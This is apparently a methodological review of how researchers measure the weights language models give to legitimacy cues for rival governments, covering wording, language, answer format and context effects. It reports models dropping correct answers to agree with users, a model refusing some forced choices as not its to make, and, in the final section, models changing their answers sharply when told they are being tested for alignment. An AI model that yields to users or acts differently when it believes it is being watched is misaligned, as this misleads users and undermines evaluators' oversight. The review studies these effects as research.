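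Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured ten models' values in two ways. The models filled in a standard questionnaire that asks how much a described person resembles the respondent. They also chose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice, where each option reflected a different value, such as security or tradition. The researchers had five language models revise each prompt, which gave five wordings. Across the five wordings, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the decisions.

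This favours measuring cue weights through judgments about cases over asking a model how much it cares about elections. The two methods also disagreed, with an average correlation of only 0.32 between a model's questionnaire scores and its choices. But the comparison somewhat overstates how stable the decisions are. Each value was an option about 6,000 times in the situations, whereas the whole questionnaire has 40 items, and an average over thousands of choices can stay level while many single choices flip in opposite directions. The revising models also had a mild instruction, which was only to make the prompt clear and suitable for language models.

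### Where they did not

*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) reports much larger effects of wording. The researchers studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to the user. Seven fairly small open-weight models first answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers named a wrong option in English and asked again. They independently varied whether they called the option possible or correct and whether they told the model to check for itself. This is a conjoint experiment with two attributes, so the stability tests used for cue weights apply directly.

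The whole design was run in three wordings. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in how often the models switched to the wrong option.

| "Possible" version | "Correct" version | Effect of calling it correct | Effect of asking for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answer: X. | Correct answer: X. | +42.5 | −13.8 |
| A possible answer is X. | The correct answer is X. | +28.5 | −11.5 |
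| Consider X as the candidate answer. | Treat X as the correct answer. | +20.1 | −27.0 |

Each effect keeps the same sign in all three wordings, but which effect is larger depends on the wording. Calling the option correct counts about three times as much as the request for a check in the first wording, two and a half times as much in the second, and less than the request in the third. Sampling error can't explain how much the effect of calling the option correct varies, because its three 95% intervals don't overlap.

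The third wording is arguably not a paraphrase, because a person can follow the instruction "Treat X as the correct answer" without believing that X is correct. But the first two wordings are very similar, and they still differ by 14 points. The table also shows that the wording of the "absent" sentence can change a weight as much as the wording of the "present" one, because a weight is the difference between the two.

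Asking for a check nearly doubled the average effect of calling the option correct, from 20.5 points to 40.2. An experimenter who adds "consider the facts independently" to a prompt about rival governments as a precaution may therefore change how much weight the model gives to signs of legitimacy.

The most extreme case was Qwen3-8B in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, where a paraphrase cut the share of switches from 70.8% (34 of 48 cases) to 4.2% (2 of 48). The sample and the model are too small to say much about the strongest current systems, which are probably much better at Twi. But the result shows that an effect can have the same direction under three wordings while a fourth nearly eliminates the behaviour.

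*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that asked models to judge answers impartially, running ten questions 20 times under each. The majority verdict changed for several questions. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the cause is unclear, but that prompt made verdicts less consistent mainly where they were already close. A model's choice between closely matched claimants could flip in the same way even if the weights it gives to signs of legitimacy had barely changed.

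In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how strongly they would support political tweets and news items on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers reworded the question and reversed the scale at the same time. After they converted the scores back to the original direction, the two versions differed by an average of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news items. These are large differences on a five-point scale, but the results can't show how much of them came from the rewording. Average differences between answers also don't show whether the attributes of a tweet or news item kept their weights.

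### What to call Taiwan

The government in Taipei, officially the Republic of China (ROC), controls Taiwan and won its elections, but few states formally recognise it. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested how the state's name affects models' answers. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, says the study scores the author's own position as positive. The probabilities below don't depend on that scoring.

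Ko tested heavily compressed versions of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ko asked each model whether statements were true, using English, Traditional Chinese (the script used in Taiwan) and Simplified Chinese (the script used in mainland China). A program converted the characters one by one, so the two Chinese versions had the same words.

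In Simplified characters, Bolt affirmed "Taiwan is part of the PRC" with a probability of 0.91. When the subject was "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability fell to 0.23. Qwen's probability changed most in English, from 0.90 to 0.29.

Ko restated 16 pairs of opposing statements in this way and scored each from −1, for the PRC's position, to +1, for the ROC's. The new wording raised both models' average scores by 0.12 to 0.25 in both scripts and in English. Some pairs had other changes too, such as "the PRC" in place of "China", but Bolt's scores also rose on the seven pairs where only the subject changed. Bolt still scored above Qwen everywhere, but in Simplified characters it went from no detectable lean under the old wording to a lean towards the ROC under the new one.

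The two names pose the same question to some readers but not to others. Ko argues that in Taiwan they mean the same thing. On the PRC's view, the ROC ceased to exist in 1949, so a question about it already assumes that it still exists. The name is a loaded label, much like "coup", and Qwen objected to it in 17 of 36 written answers, either calling the ROC "so-called" or saying that there was no such state.

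"China" causes a different problem. The ROC's constitutional tradition also uses the word for the ROC, so a statement about "China" makes a different claim from one about the PRC. In Traditional characters, Bolt gave a probability of 0.48 to the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China's territory, and 0.03 to the version that named the PRC.

Similar questions about the same facts could also get very different answers. These are the probabilities that Bolt would say yes to five direct questions.

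| Question | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Taiwan part of the PRC? | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Does Taiwan belong to the PRC? | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Is Taiwan under PRC jurisdiction? | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Is Taiwan a country? | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Is the ROC a sovereign state? | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The first two questions mean nearly the same thing, but in Traditional characters the answer to one is close to 50/50 and the answer to the other is a clear no. The gap between the last two comes partly from the name. In a second run in Traditional characters, Bolt gave a probability of 0.22 that "Taiwan" is a country and 0.55 that "the ROC (Taiwan)" is one.

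The jurisdiction question matters most for cue weights because it closely resembles the territorial control cue. The PRC does not govern Taiwan, so a "yes" answer is a factual error, whatever one thinks of the PRC's claim. If a model gets the facts of control wrong in one script, an experiment that uses a real country may measure what the model learned in training instead of how the facts in the prompt affect its answers. An invented country avoids this problem, although its name still needs care. In the hotel audit, invented names chosen to suggest nothing had a small but detectable effect on the choices, but this didn't distort the weights because the researchers had assigned the names at random.

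### The language of the prompt

Script had a larger effect on Bolt than the name did. Bolt affirmed the statement that Taiwan is part of the PRC with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Its average score on the 16 pairs was 0.58 in Traditional characters and 0.05 in Simplified, and using the ROC's full name narrowed that gap only from 0.53 to 0.49. Poor reading of Simplified characters can't explain the gap, because neither model's scores on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea differed by more than 0.02 between the two scripts.

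Ko suggests that the script indicates where a text comes from. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, those that mentioned Taiwan used the PRC's political vocabulary 3.7 times as often when written in Simplified characters as in Traditional ones. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the sample is not either model's training data.

Ko's earlier study, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and in English. The summary reports a language bias in 15 of the models, but the results table shows a difference for only 12. In a test of each model's paired answers, only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant, and barely so. It passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, so its answers were further from the PRC's position in Chinese. The scoring is also somewhat doubtful, because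 Ko later found that lists of forbidden phrases like the ones in this study can fail an answer for reporting the PRC's claim, or even for denying it.

Alali and colleagues looked at a wider range of disputes. For seven issues between countries with different languages, they asked seven models the same questions in both languages. The model's stance reversed in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece on the Aegean islands when the prompt was in Greek, and with Turkey when it was in Turkish.

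Machine translation turned at least one paraphrase into a different question. The English prompt asks which side "is justified" in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but the Russian version printed in the paper asks roughly which side "came forward" in it. The error doesn't seem to have affected the results on that issue, since all seven models kept their stance. Even so, a speaker of each language should check the prompts before anyone attributes a difference between languages to the model.

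Almost all of this evidence concerns verdicts, which can change even if the weights don't. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, comes closer to measuring the weight given to an electoral mandate. Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In two separate conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian, the model translated the English text, analysed its political meaning and described the people who had signed it.

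Both analyses reported that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote. The Russian one treated that mandate as nearly decisive. It called the signatories a "quasi-elite" whose influence did not come from elections, and described their statement as an attempt to limit the sovereignty of an elected government. The Ukrainian one called them a professionalised civic elite and described the statement as a restraint on power from below, in a conflict between two sources of legitimacy. Smirnov interprets the Russian analysis as a majoritarian theory of democracy and the Ukrainian one as a constrained theory.

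If that reading is right, the language had a structural effect: it changed how much an election counts. But Smirnov acknowledges that the difference could be chance, because there was only one conversation per language. The model also produced its own translation before the analysis, so by then the two conversations contained different texts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared real leaders and found that most models' preference for democratic ones was smaller in Mandarin. This is better evidence that language can change something like a weight, although the leaders differ in many other ways.

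### From hotels to governments

The nine hotel templates changed only the words around the facts, and a price of $189 a night means the same thing in any template. Even when the researchers rewrote the cards as web search results, they kept the numbers, and no weight moved by more than 1.3 points. "She has a democratic mandate" is much less definite than a price. It leaves open who was allowed to stand and who counted the votes, and a paraphrase such as "she won the election" may lead a model to infer something different.

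The twelve hotel models all preferred high ratings and low prices, but they differed more on the eco-certificate, whose importance is debatable. Its weight ranged from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another. These differences are between models, not wordings, so they are only weak evidence of how rewording might affect the weight of contested political facts.

A model's stability under rewording on one task is a poor guide to its stability on another. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), researchers had models play the participants in psychological studies and scored how well they reproduced known human behaviour. Across three wordings with the same information, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 1.3 points for one study and by 13.3 for another.

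Answers to political questions vary just as much. Alali and colleagues asked each of their 24 direct questions in three wordings. In 42 of 216 combinations of model and issue, about a fifth, at least one wording produced the opposite stance. This happened with eight of the nine models on Kashmir, but with only one on who owns Crimea. Some of these flips must be due to chance, because the researchers took one answer per wording at a high temperature, but chance doesn't easily explain why the flips cluster on Kashmir.

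The hotel result supports the method more than any forecast about governments. It shows that a conjoint experiment can give steady weights when the facts are plain, which is a reason to write political cues as plainly as possible. "She won 54% of the vote in an election open to all parties" is closer to a hotel rating than "she has a democratic mandate" is. This specific wording narrows the finding, because the experiment then measures the weight of one kind of election victory. Some details would also introduce another cue. Saying that foreign governments accepted the election result, for example, would make the mandate clearer but mix in recognition.

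## Do forced choices and rating scales give the same weights?

Forced choices and rating scales generally give different weights, even when the model is perfectly consistent. A pair of ratings shows how far apart two claimants are, whereas a choice shows only which one is ahead. Part of the difference in weights is therefore arithmetical and is not evidence that the model is inconsistent.

### What a choice does to the weights

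Suppose there are two claimants and two cues, constitutional procedure and electoral mandate, and a separate coin toss decides whether each claimant has each cue. The model adds 30 points for procedure and 20 for mandate, always picks the claimant with the higher total, and splits ties evenly. Each claimant is then equally likely to have 0, 20, 30 or 50 points. If a win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, the chance of winning with a given total is the average result against the four possible rival totals.

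| Claimant has | Points | Rivals beaten | Rivals tied | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither cue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| mandate only | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| procedure only | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0.625 |
| both cues | 50 | 3 | 1 | 0.875 |

Averaged over the other cue, the AMCEs are:

$$\text{Procedure: } \frac{0.625+0.875}{2}-\frac{0.125+0.375}{2}=0.50$$

$$\text{Mandate: } \frac{0.375+0.875}{2}-\frac{0.125+0.625}{2}=0.25$$

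Procedure counted 1.5 times as much as mandate in the ratings, but it counts twice as much in the forced choices. If mandate were worth 20 points, the four profiles would finish in the same order whether procedure were worth 21 points or 100, so the table and both AMCEs would not change. With two cues, a ratio of 2 in the choices is therefore compatible with any ratio above 1 in the ratings. If both cues were worth 20 points, both AMCEs would be 0.375, and one extra point for procedure would change them to 0.50 for procedure and 0.25 for mandate.

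A model that compared options on procedure first, and used mandate only to break ties, would also produce 0.50 and 0.25. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a conjoint study of how people choose between infographics, cites earlier research in which forced choices encouraged people to decide this way, by the most salient attribute. If models do the same, the format really changes the judgment, but an experiment with only two cues could not detect that change.

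More cues make the distortion smaller. The table applies a forced choice to the four weights of the original worked example.

| Format and rule | Procedure | Mandate | Control | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Choice, higher total wins | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
| Choice, cues in strict order of priority | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

With four cues, several small ones can sometimes outweigh a large one, so the choices partly reflect the size of each cue's effect. Procedure now counts 1.67 times as much as mandate, closer to the true 1.5. But a cue's weight in a forced choice then depends on which other cues the experimenter included. Procedure's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.47 when control and recognition are added, although the model hasn't changed. The last two rows are also so close that an experiment would need small standard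 errors to distinguish a model that adds up points from one that follows a strict order.

Some randomness in the choices also helps. Suppose the model's chance of picking the stronger claimant rises with the size of the lead along a logistic curve, and is 73% when the lead is 20 points. In the two-cue experiment, weights of 30 and 20 then give AMCEs of about 0.30 and 0.19, a ratio of 1.55. Weights of 21 and 20 give about 0.22 and 0.21.

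Of the four tests of stability, the same-size test can't apply here because one format gives points and the other gives probabilities. The same-ratios test could fail a model whose judgments are consistent across the two formats. The same-ranking test is fair if the cues add up without interacting and are equally common, because the claimant with only the heavier cue then beats the claimant with only the lighter one. If the cues interact, the formats may not even agree on a cue's sign. Suppose control is worth 50 points, and recognition adds 10 points for a claimant who has control but takes off 1 point for a claimant who doesn't, perhaps because it looks like foreign meddling. Recognition then has an average weight of 4.5 points in the ratings but zero in the choices, because it moves a claimant with control up one place and a claimant without control down one place.

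Of the four standards, same ranking is therefore the strictest that a change of format has to meet, and it applies only to cues that don't interact much. Anyone who runs both formats can check more directly by predicting the winner of each pair from the ratings and counting how often the model picks the other claimant.

### Floors, ceilings and favourite numbers

A rating scale can hide a ten-point difference, even though a forced choice can make a one-point difference look like a clear preference.

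Suppose the model in the worked example answers on a five-point scale, which rounds each score to the nearest of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The estimated weights of procedure and mandate are then 28.1 and 21.9, close to the true 30 and 20. But control and recognition both get an estimated weight of 3.1, although their true weights are 10 and 5. The forced choice preserved that two-to-one ratio.

A rating scale's upper limit reduces the measured weights when strong claimants reach it. If every claimant started at 60 points, one with both procedure and mandate should score 110 but could get only 100. The two-cue experiment would then give weights of 25 for procedure and 15 for mandate. The lower limit has the same effect when weak claimants reach it.

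In practice, models often use only some of the scores a prompt allows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half points, but all 15 of its marks in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written comments were coherent legal analysis, so the poor marking did not come from a failure to read the essays. With a judge like this, a weak cue usually leaves the score unchanged but occasionally moves it by four points. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found a milder pattern on a clinical scale from 0 to 5, where GPT-5 tended to give 1 when the correct score was 0, and 4 when it was 5.

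In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark the same answers on thirteen scales and converted the marks to a range of 0 to 100. They compared a 0-to-5 scale with the other twelve, and 14.2% of the marks on those twelve differed from the 0-to-5 mark by more than ten points. Marks were less stable on tasks that required judgment than on tasks with a checkable answer. Some of the scales were ones nobody would normally use. On a scale from 6 to 7, 16% of marks moved by more than ten points, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, probably because the model treats 7 as full marks, which converts to only 80 on the second scale.

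Political ratings have similar problems. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate news sentences with a political leaning, film reviews and online comments on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as replacing 0 to 10 with −5 to +5, moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average. It also moved about 20% of the texts between the low, middle and high categories. A detailed scoring guide didn't help.

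Toxicity was the most sensitive of the three subjects, especially to negative numbers. Jo and colleagues point out that it was the only one that runs from absence to presence, whereas political leaning and sentiment run between two opposites. Legitimacy could fit either description. On a scale from 0 to 10, the lowest score may mean that a claimant has no particular right to rule, while on a scale from −5 to +5 it may mean that she is a usurper. A coup would probably carry more weight on the second scale.

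None of these studies estimated weights, so the figures don't show how much of the change is structural. The best number of points for a rating scale is also unclear. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed with human judges best on a 0-to-5 scale and worst on a 0-to-10 scale. But the scale with the best agreement may not be the best for measuring a small weight, and six points may be too few to detect the effect of a cue like recognition.

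### What a neutral answer changes

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the clearest example of the effect of omitting a neutral option. An earlier forced-choice experiment had suggested that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan et al. asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would rather save, covering every pair of eleven countries in both orders. The model chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale with that option in the middle, but its answers produced a ranking of countries on a four-point scale without it.

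This result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have no preference and break ties in some regular way when the prompt requires a choice. Or it may have a slight preference that it doesn't express when a neutral answer is available, perhaps because its training discouraged such comparisons. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A habit of picking the first or second option doesn't explain the ranking, because each country appeared in both positions equally often. The result comes from only one model, released in 2024.

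Most people consider two lives equal, so "no preference" is the answer one would hope for. Two claimants with different cues usually aren't equal, so a model may use the neutral answer less. Still, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that models often use it on questions about values. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, matters more, and allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. When the models were then given concrete dilemmas in which the values conflicted, the Llama models mostly chose a side, while versions of a small Mistral model were neutral in nearly every case.

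Mahajan and co-authors then checked whether each model ranked the values similarly in the abstract questions and in the dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers only for the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking, the match improved. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This may be because the remaining answers were the firm ones. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because too few decisive answers remained to build a ranking.

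A neutral option can change the estimated cue weights, as the two-cue example shows. Suppose the model again gives 30 points for procedure and 20 for mandate, but answers "equal" whenever the totals are within ten points. The only new tie is between a claimant with procedure alone and one with mandate alone, which was the only pair of profiles that showed which cue was heavier. If the experimenter counts each tie as half a win, both AMCEs become 0.375. The true ratio of the weights is 1.5, but the estimated ratio is 2 with the forced choice and 1 with the neutral option.

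Dropping the neutral answers is worse, because it leaves only the lopsided pairs and raises both AMCEs to 0.60. An experimenter who offers a neutral answer should count it as half a win for each side and report how often the model used it. The ranking test also becomes less demanding, since two cues of different weight can come out equal.

### Scale direction and option order

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* reversed its rating scale in a reworded prompt, so that 5 meant "strongly oppose" instead of "extremely likely" to endorse a text. If a model tends to answer 4 whatever the labels are, its second answer becomes a 2 when converted to the original direction, and the two versions differ by two points. About 29% of the ratings of tweets and 20% of those of news items moved by more than one point. The researchers say that their main patterns remained broadly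 consistent. All six models were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters.

Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answers without rewording the questions, so that 1 stood for "not at all important" instead of "very important". In a separate test, they asked for the words of the answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of average human answers across countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

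Forced choices have a similar problem, because models can favor an option for its position. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4 picked the option in one particular position up to 91.67% of the time. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't eliminate this bias. The standard remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. With two options, this only doubles the number of prompts.

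Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this remedy can hide a model's preference for one letter. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options, labelled A and B, and collected 20 answers in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in each order. It therefore picked each option exactly half the time, as a model with balanced views would. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, and so picked the same option 93% of the time.

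Won and colleagues call this position lock. They measure it by counting the dilemmas in which the most common letter is the same in both orders. A model with no preference would show this by chance in about 34% of dilemmas, rather than 50%, because 20 answers often split evenly and an even split doesn't count as a lock. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18. Position lock isn't a fixed feature of a model, since Opus was locked less often when the researchers accessed it directly instead of through a subscription tool, and even less often when they also turned on reasoning.

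The effect on cue weights depends on when the model locks. If it locks on half of all pairs, regardless of the claimants, the two-cue weights fall from 0.50 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.125, so their ratio stays the same. If it locks only when the claimants are close, the pair that compares procedure alone with mandate alone again becomes a tie, and both weights are 0.375. A neutral option gives the same weights, although here the model never rated the claimants equal.

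Some studies score a model that always picks the same letter as if it were undecided. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had models choose one personal attribute from each of 496 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. If the two orders gave conflicting results, it recorded a tie and gave each attribute half a win. This is a sensible way to stop position from favouring either attribute, and a study of rival governments can use it if it also reports, for each pair, whether the model kept choosing the same letter.

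Removing the option letters may also help. In one experiment that Didenko and colleagues describe, this greatly reduced the bias of several models, which suggests that an option's letter often affects the choice more than its position does. A model could answer with the claimant's name instead, although names also have small effects on the choice.

### Where researchers compared formats

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, offer the most reassuring comparison. They had models play 50 fictional characters in 500 awkward social situations and choose whether to fake an emotion, talk themselves into feeling it, or show their real one. Across the characters, they correlated each personality trait with how often the model chose each response. Conscientious characters, for example, more often talked themselves into feeling the emotion. To check that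 the forced choice hadn't created these patterns, they had GPT-5.4 rate how likely each response was instead of choosing one. The correlations broadly kept their direction.

This is roughly a test of sign, and the arithmetic above suggests that a consistent model would pass it. The Colombian survey of armed groups found a similar result in people, whose main weights kept the same order in both formats.

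*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on questions where a gender stereotype might influence the answer, such as whether the boy or the girl in a story is bad at maths. The models picked from a list, rated a statement about one of the two characters, or replied in their own words. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three when it picked from a list and the least biased when it replied in its own words.

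Merzlyakova and her co-authors attribute this to what each format allows. With a list, the models picked the stereotyped answer. In free text, they more often avoided a definite answer. On rating scales, they often gave strong ratings both for and against the stereotype, and these cancelled out in the average, so the researchers also counted how many answers were extreme. Opposite effects can cancel in an AMCE too, which is another reason to look at the individual rows.

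The reversal is only limited evidence that cue weights depend on response format. The bias score is something like the weight of a single cue, gender, and the order of the models on that score changed. The ranking test compares several cues within one model, which this study didn't do. Merzlyakova and colleagues also warn that a new format can change the task. A model can agree with two statements when it rates them separately, but it has to reject one when it picks from a list.

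Yes/no questions can also push a model towards one answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked language models whether one business model was better than another. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered no, but it leaned towards yes when it used a five-point scale or gave a probability from 0 to 100. A model that answers no to nearly every question would give nearly every claimant the same verdict, so all the cue weights would be close to zero.

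*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found the same habit in an experiment with 48 real Swiss referendums, where Grok voted yes on three and Mistral on eight. Both models rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so the cause looks more like an aversion to change than a political leaning. Asking the model to choose between two claimants avoids the problem because neither answer is a no.

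Barmettler's main result is that the models agreed with different parties on those referendums than on Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates and offers four answers from no to yes. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, and agreement fell towards the right. The correlation between a party's left–right position and the models' agreement with it averaged −0.77 across the eight models compared. On the referendums it averaged +0.34, and most of the models agreed most with the centre. How far left a model stood on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referendums.

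The change from four answers to two can't easily explain this. According to Barmettler, merging the four answers into yes and no lowers agreement with every party but can't reverse the slope, though he says he can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. He thinks the main reason may be that a referendum is about a specific law with costs, which a cautious model will reject more often than a principle. He also compared the models with individual members of parliament on Smartvote, but with each party's official recommendation on the referendums. That could lower the Smartvote scores of parties whose members disagree.

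Asking about a principle and asking about a specific law count as different questions under the test for paraphrases, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. But like Huang and colleagues' comparison of questionnaires and decisions, it supports asking about particular cases.

### Which format to use for rival governments

The strongest argument for a forced choice is that real decisions often take this form. A bank that holds a country's reserves has to take instructions from one government and can't split the money between rival claimants. Normally only one of two rivals can be the rightful government of the whole country, but separate ratings don't force the model to respect that. A forced choice also detects small differences that a coarse scale would hide. However, it reveals little about how large the differences are, and position lock can distort the results without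 showing up in the average.

Ratings are better than forced choices for measuring how a model trades one cue against another, because they record how far apart two profiles are. They also need fewer prompts, since sixteen profiles take sixteen ratings but form 120 pairs. A scale from 0 to 100 can show a weight of five points if the model uses the numbers in between, which the experimenter can check by listing the values that occur. If the model uses only three or four values, the small weights mean very little.

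Whether the model sees one claimant at a time or both together also matters. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with job application letters, models gave more extreme answers when they compared two letters than when they rated each separately. The difference was statistically clear for three of the six cultural traits studied. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that ratings also spread differently when a model could see its own earlier ratings, even with the same answer format. Rating both claimants in one prompt is therefore a third format, with some of the features of a forced choice.

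Free text comes closest to how people use these models, and it lets a model respond that the answer depends on what "legitimate" means. But the text has to be turned into data. Merzlyakova and her co-authors used another language model for this, and they warn that it may have classed some indirect answers as no answer, which would make the tested models look less biased than they are. Free text is probably most useful on a sample of the profiles, to check whether the fixed answers leave out something the model would otherwise write.

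The case for a "cannot say" option is stronger here than in most experiments, because a tie between two equally good claims is different from a prompt that gives too little information to judge them. Mahajan and colleagues used "equal" and "depends" to separate the two cases. Some models decline to choose even when the prompt doesn't allow it. In one of the set-ups that Won and his co-authors tried, Opus refused 10.3% of the forced choices. The reasons it gave were that a single letter would distort the judgment or that the decision wasn't its to make. It never refused through the subscription tool, so an experiment that used only that tool would have missed these objections.

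How often models decline to answer also depends on the length of the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the Swiss referendums when given a short German summary, and on 13% when given the full official text. A description of a claimant in four short lines is much closer in length to the summary.

For these reasons "cannot say" should be a separate result, not half a win. The experimenter can estimate each cue's weight on this answer, as for the other answers, by comparing how often the model declines with and without the cue. If a model declined 40% of the time when no foreign state recognised either claimant and 10% when one of them had recognition, that would be an effect of recognition that neither a forced choice nor a rating could show.

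## Do the role, the task or being tested change the weights?

An experimenter can change the situation in which a model answers while keeping the question, the facts and the answer format the same. She can tell the model that it is a judge, have it answer while writing a news article, or mention that someone is testing it. Any of these might change the weights, and sometimes they should, because a judge and a soldier have different duties towards two rival governments. Testing is the simplest case to start with because it gives nobody a new duty.

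### One sentence about a test

Chupilkin's two war prompts put the model in the role of a country's leader and gave it five forecasts about the war. They were identical except that one began with "You are tested for alignment with human values".

The extra sentence lowered the average willingness to start the war from 20.72 to 7.29 out of 100, a fall of 13.43 points (95% interval 10.65 to 16.20). Willingness fell in all 20 models, which came from 13 developers. The falls ranged from 5.41 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

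The table shows the structural effect, as distinct from the level effect above. Each figure is the average effect of moving a forecast from low to high, measured in standard deviations of a model's own scores under that prompt.

| Forecast | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
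| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Success counted about 1.4 times as much as civilian victims without the sentence and about 0.9 times as much with it. The weights on success and domestic support fell by far more than chance would explain, but the small rise for civilian victims could be chance. Military victims and economic cost also lost weight, which is odd if the models had simply become more careful about harm. Chupilkin thinks the sentence mainly suppressed the reasons in favour of war.

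He also looked at which forecast had the largest weight in each model. Without the sentence, success had the largest weight in 17 models and civilian victims in three. With it, civilian victims had the largest weight in 12 and success in eight. Nine models switched from success to civilian victims and none switched the other way, although only three could have. The weight of success fell in 19 of the 20 models, while the weight of civilian victims rose in 12 and fell in eight.

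### Why the scores need standardising, and what a floor does

The raw weights all shrank under the test sentence because the models used a much narrower range of scores. Chupilkin standardised the scores so that this shrinkage alone would not look like a change in priorities.

The standardised weights fell partly because the answers depended less predictably on the forecasts overall. With balanced low/high factors, the sum of the squared standardised weights, divided by four, is the share of the variation in answers that the five forecasts explain. That share is about 63% without the sentence and 38% with it. The rest comes from chance, the effects of particular combinations of forecasts, and differences between models. The ratio between two weights is safer evidence of a change in priorities, because anything that shrinks both weights by the same proportion cancels out.

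Even ratios become unreliable when many answers hit the bottom of the scale. In the worked example with four cues, procedure is worth 30 points and mandate 20. Suppose a test sentence lowers every claimant's score by 60 points, but no score can go below zero. Eleven of the sixteen profiles now score zero, and the estimated weights are 9.4 for procedure, 8.1 for mandate, 3.1 for control and 1.9 for recognition. Procedure now seems to count only 1.15 times as much as mandate, down from 1.5, although the model's priorities haven't changed. If the sentence lowers scores by 80 points, only the claimant with all four cues scores above zero, and all four weights are equal. Standardising can't restore the original ratios, because it multiplies every weight by the same number.

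A floor can't reverse the order of two weights, though, at least in a model that adds up points and answers without random variation. The claimant with only the heavier cue may tie with the claimant who has only the lighter one, but never scores below her. So something else must explain the nine switches. The obvious explanation is that the weights really changed, but chance could account for a few of the switches, in models whose two weights were already close.

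The most extreme case is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average rating fell from 26.83 to 0.06 under the test sentence, so its 320 ratings there add up to only about 19 points. If it answered in whole numbers, at least 300 of those ratings were zero, and its standardised weights depend on at most 20 nonzero answers. Its weight on success fell more than any other model's, as did its weight on civilian victims, which Chupilkin attributes to the floor effect. For a model like this, it is better to report that the weights could not be measured than that they changed.

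### What the test sentence does and doesn't establish

Chupilkin names five limits of his experiment. He tested only one, unusually blunt sentence. He labelled the number of dead only "low" or "high", so the results don't show how models respond to actual numbers. He picked the 20 models for breadth, so his intervals don't describe models in general. Companies can change a model without notice, and he left the temperature at each provider's default. Finally, a change in answers can't reveal what a model intends, so the experiment doesn't show that any model was faking.

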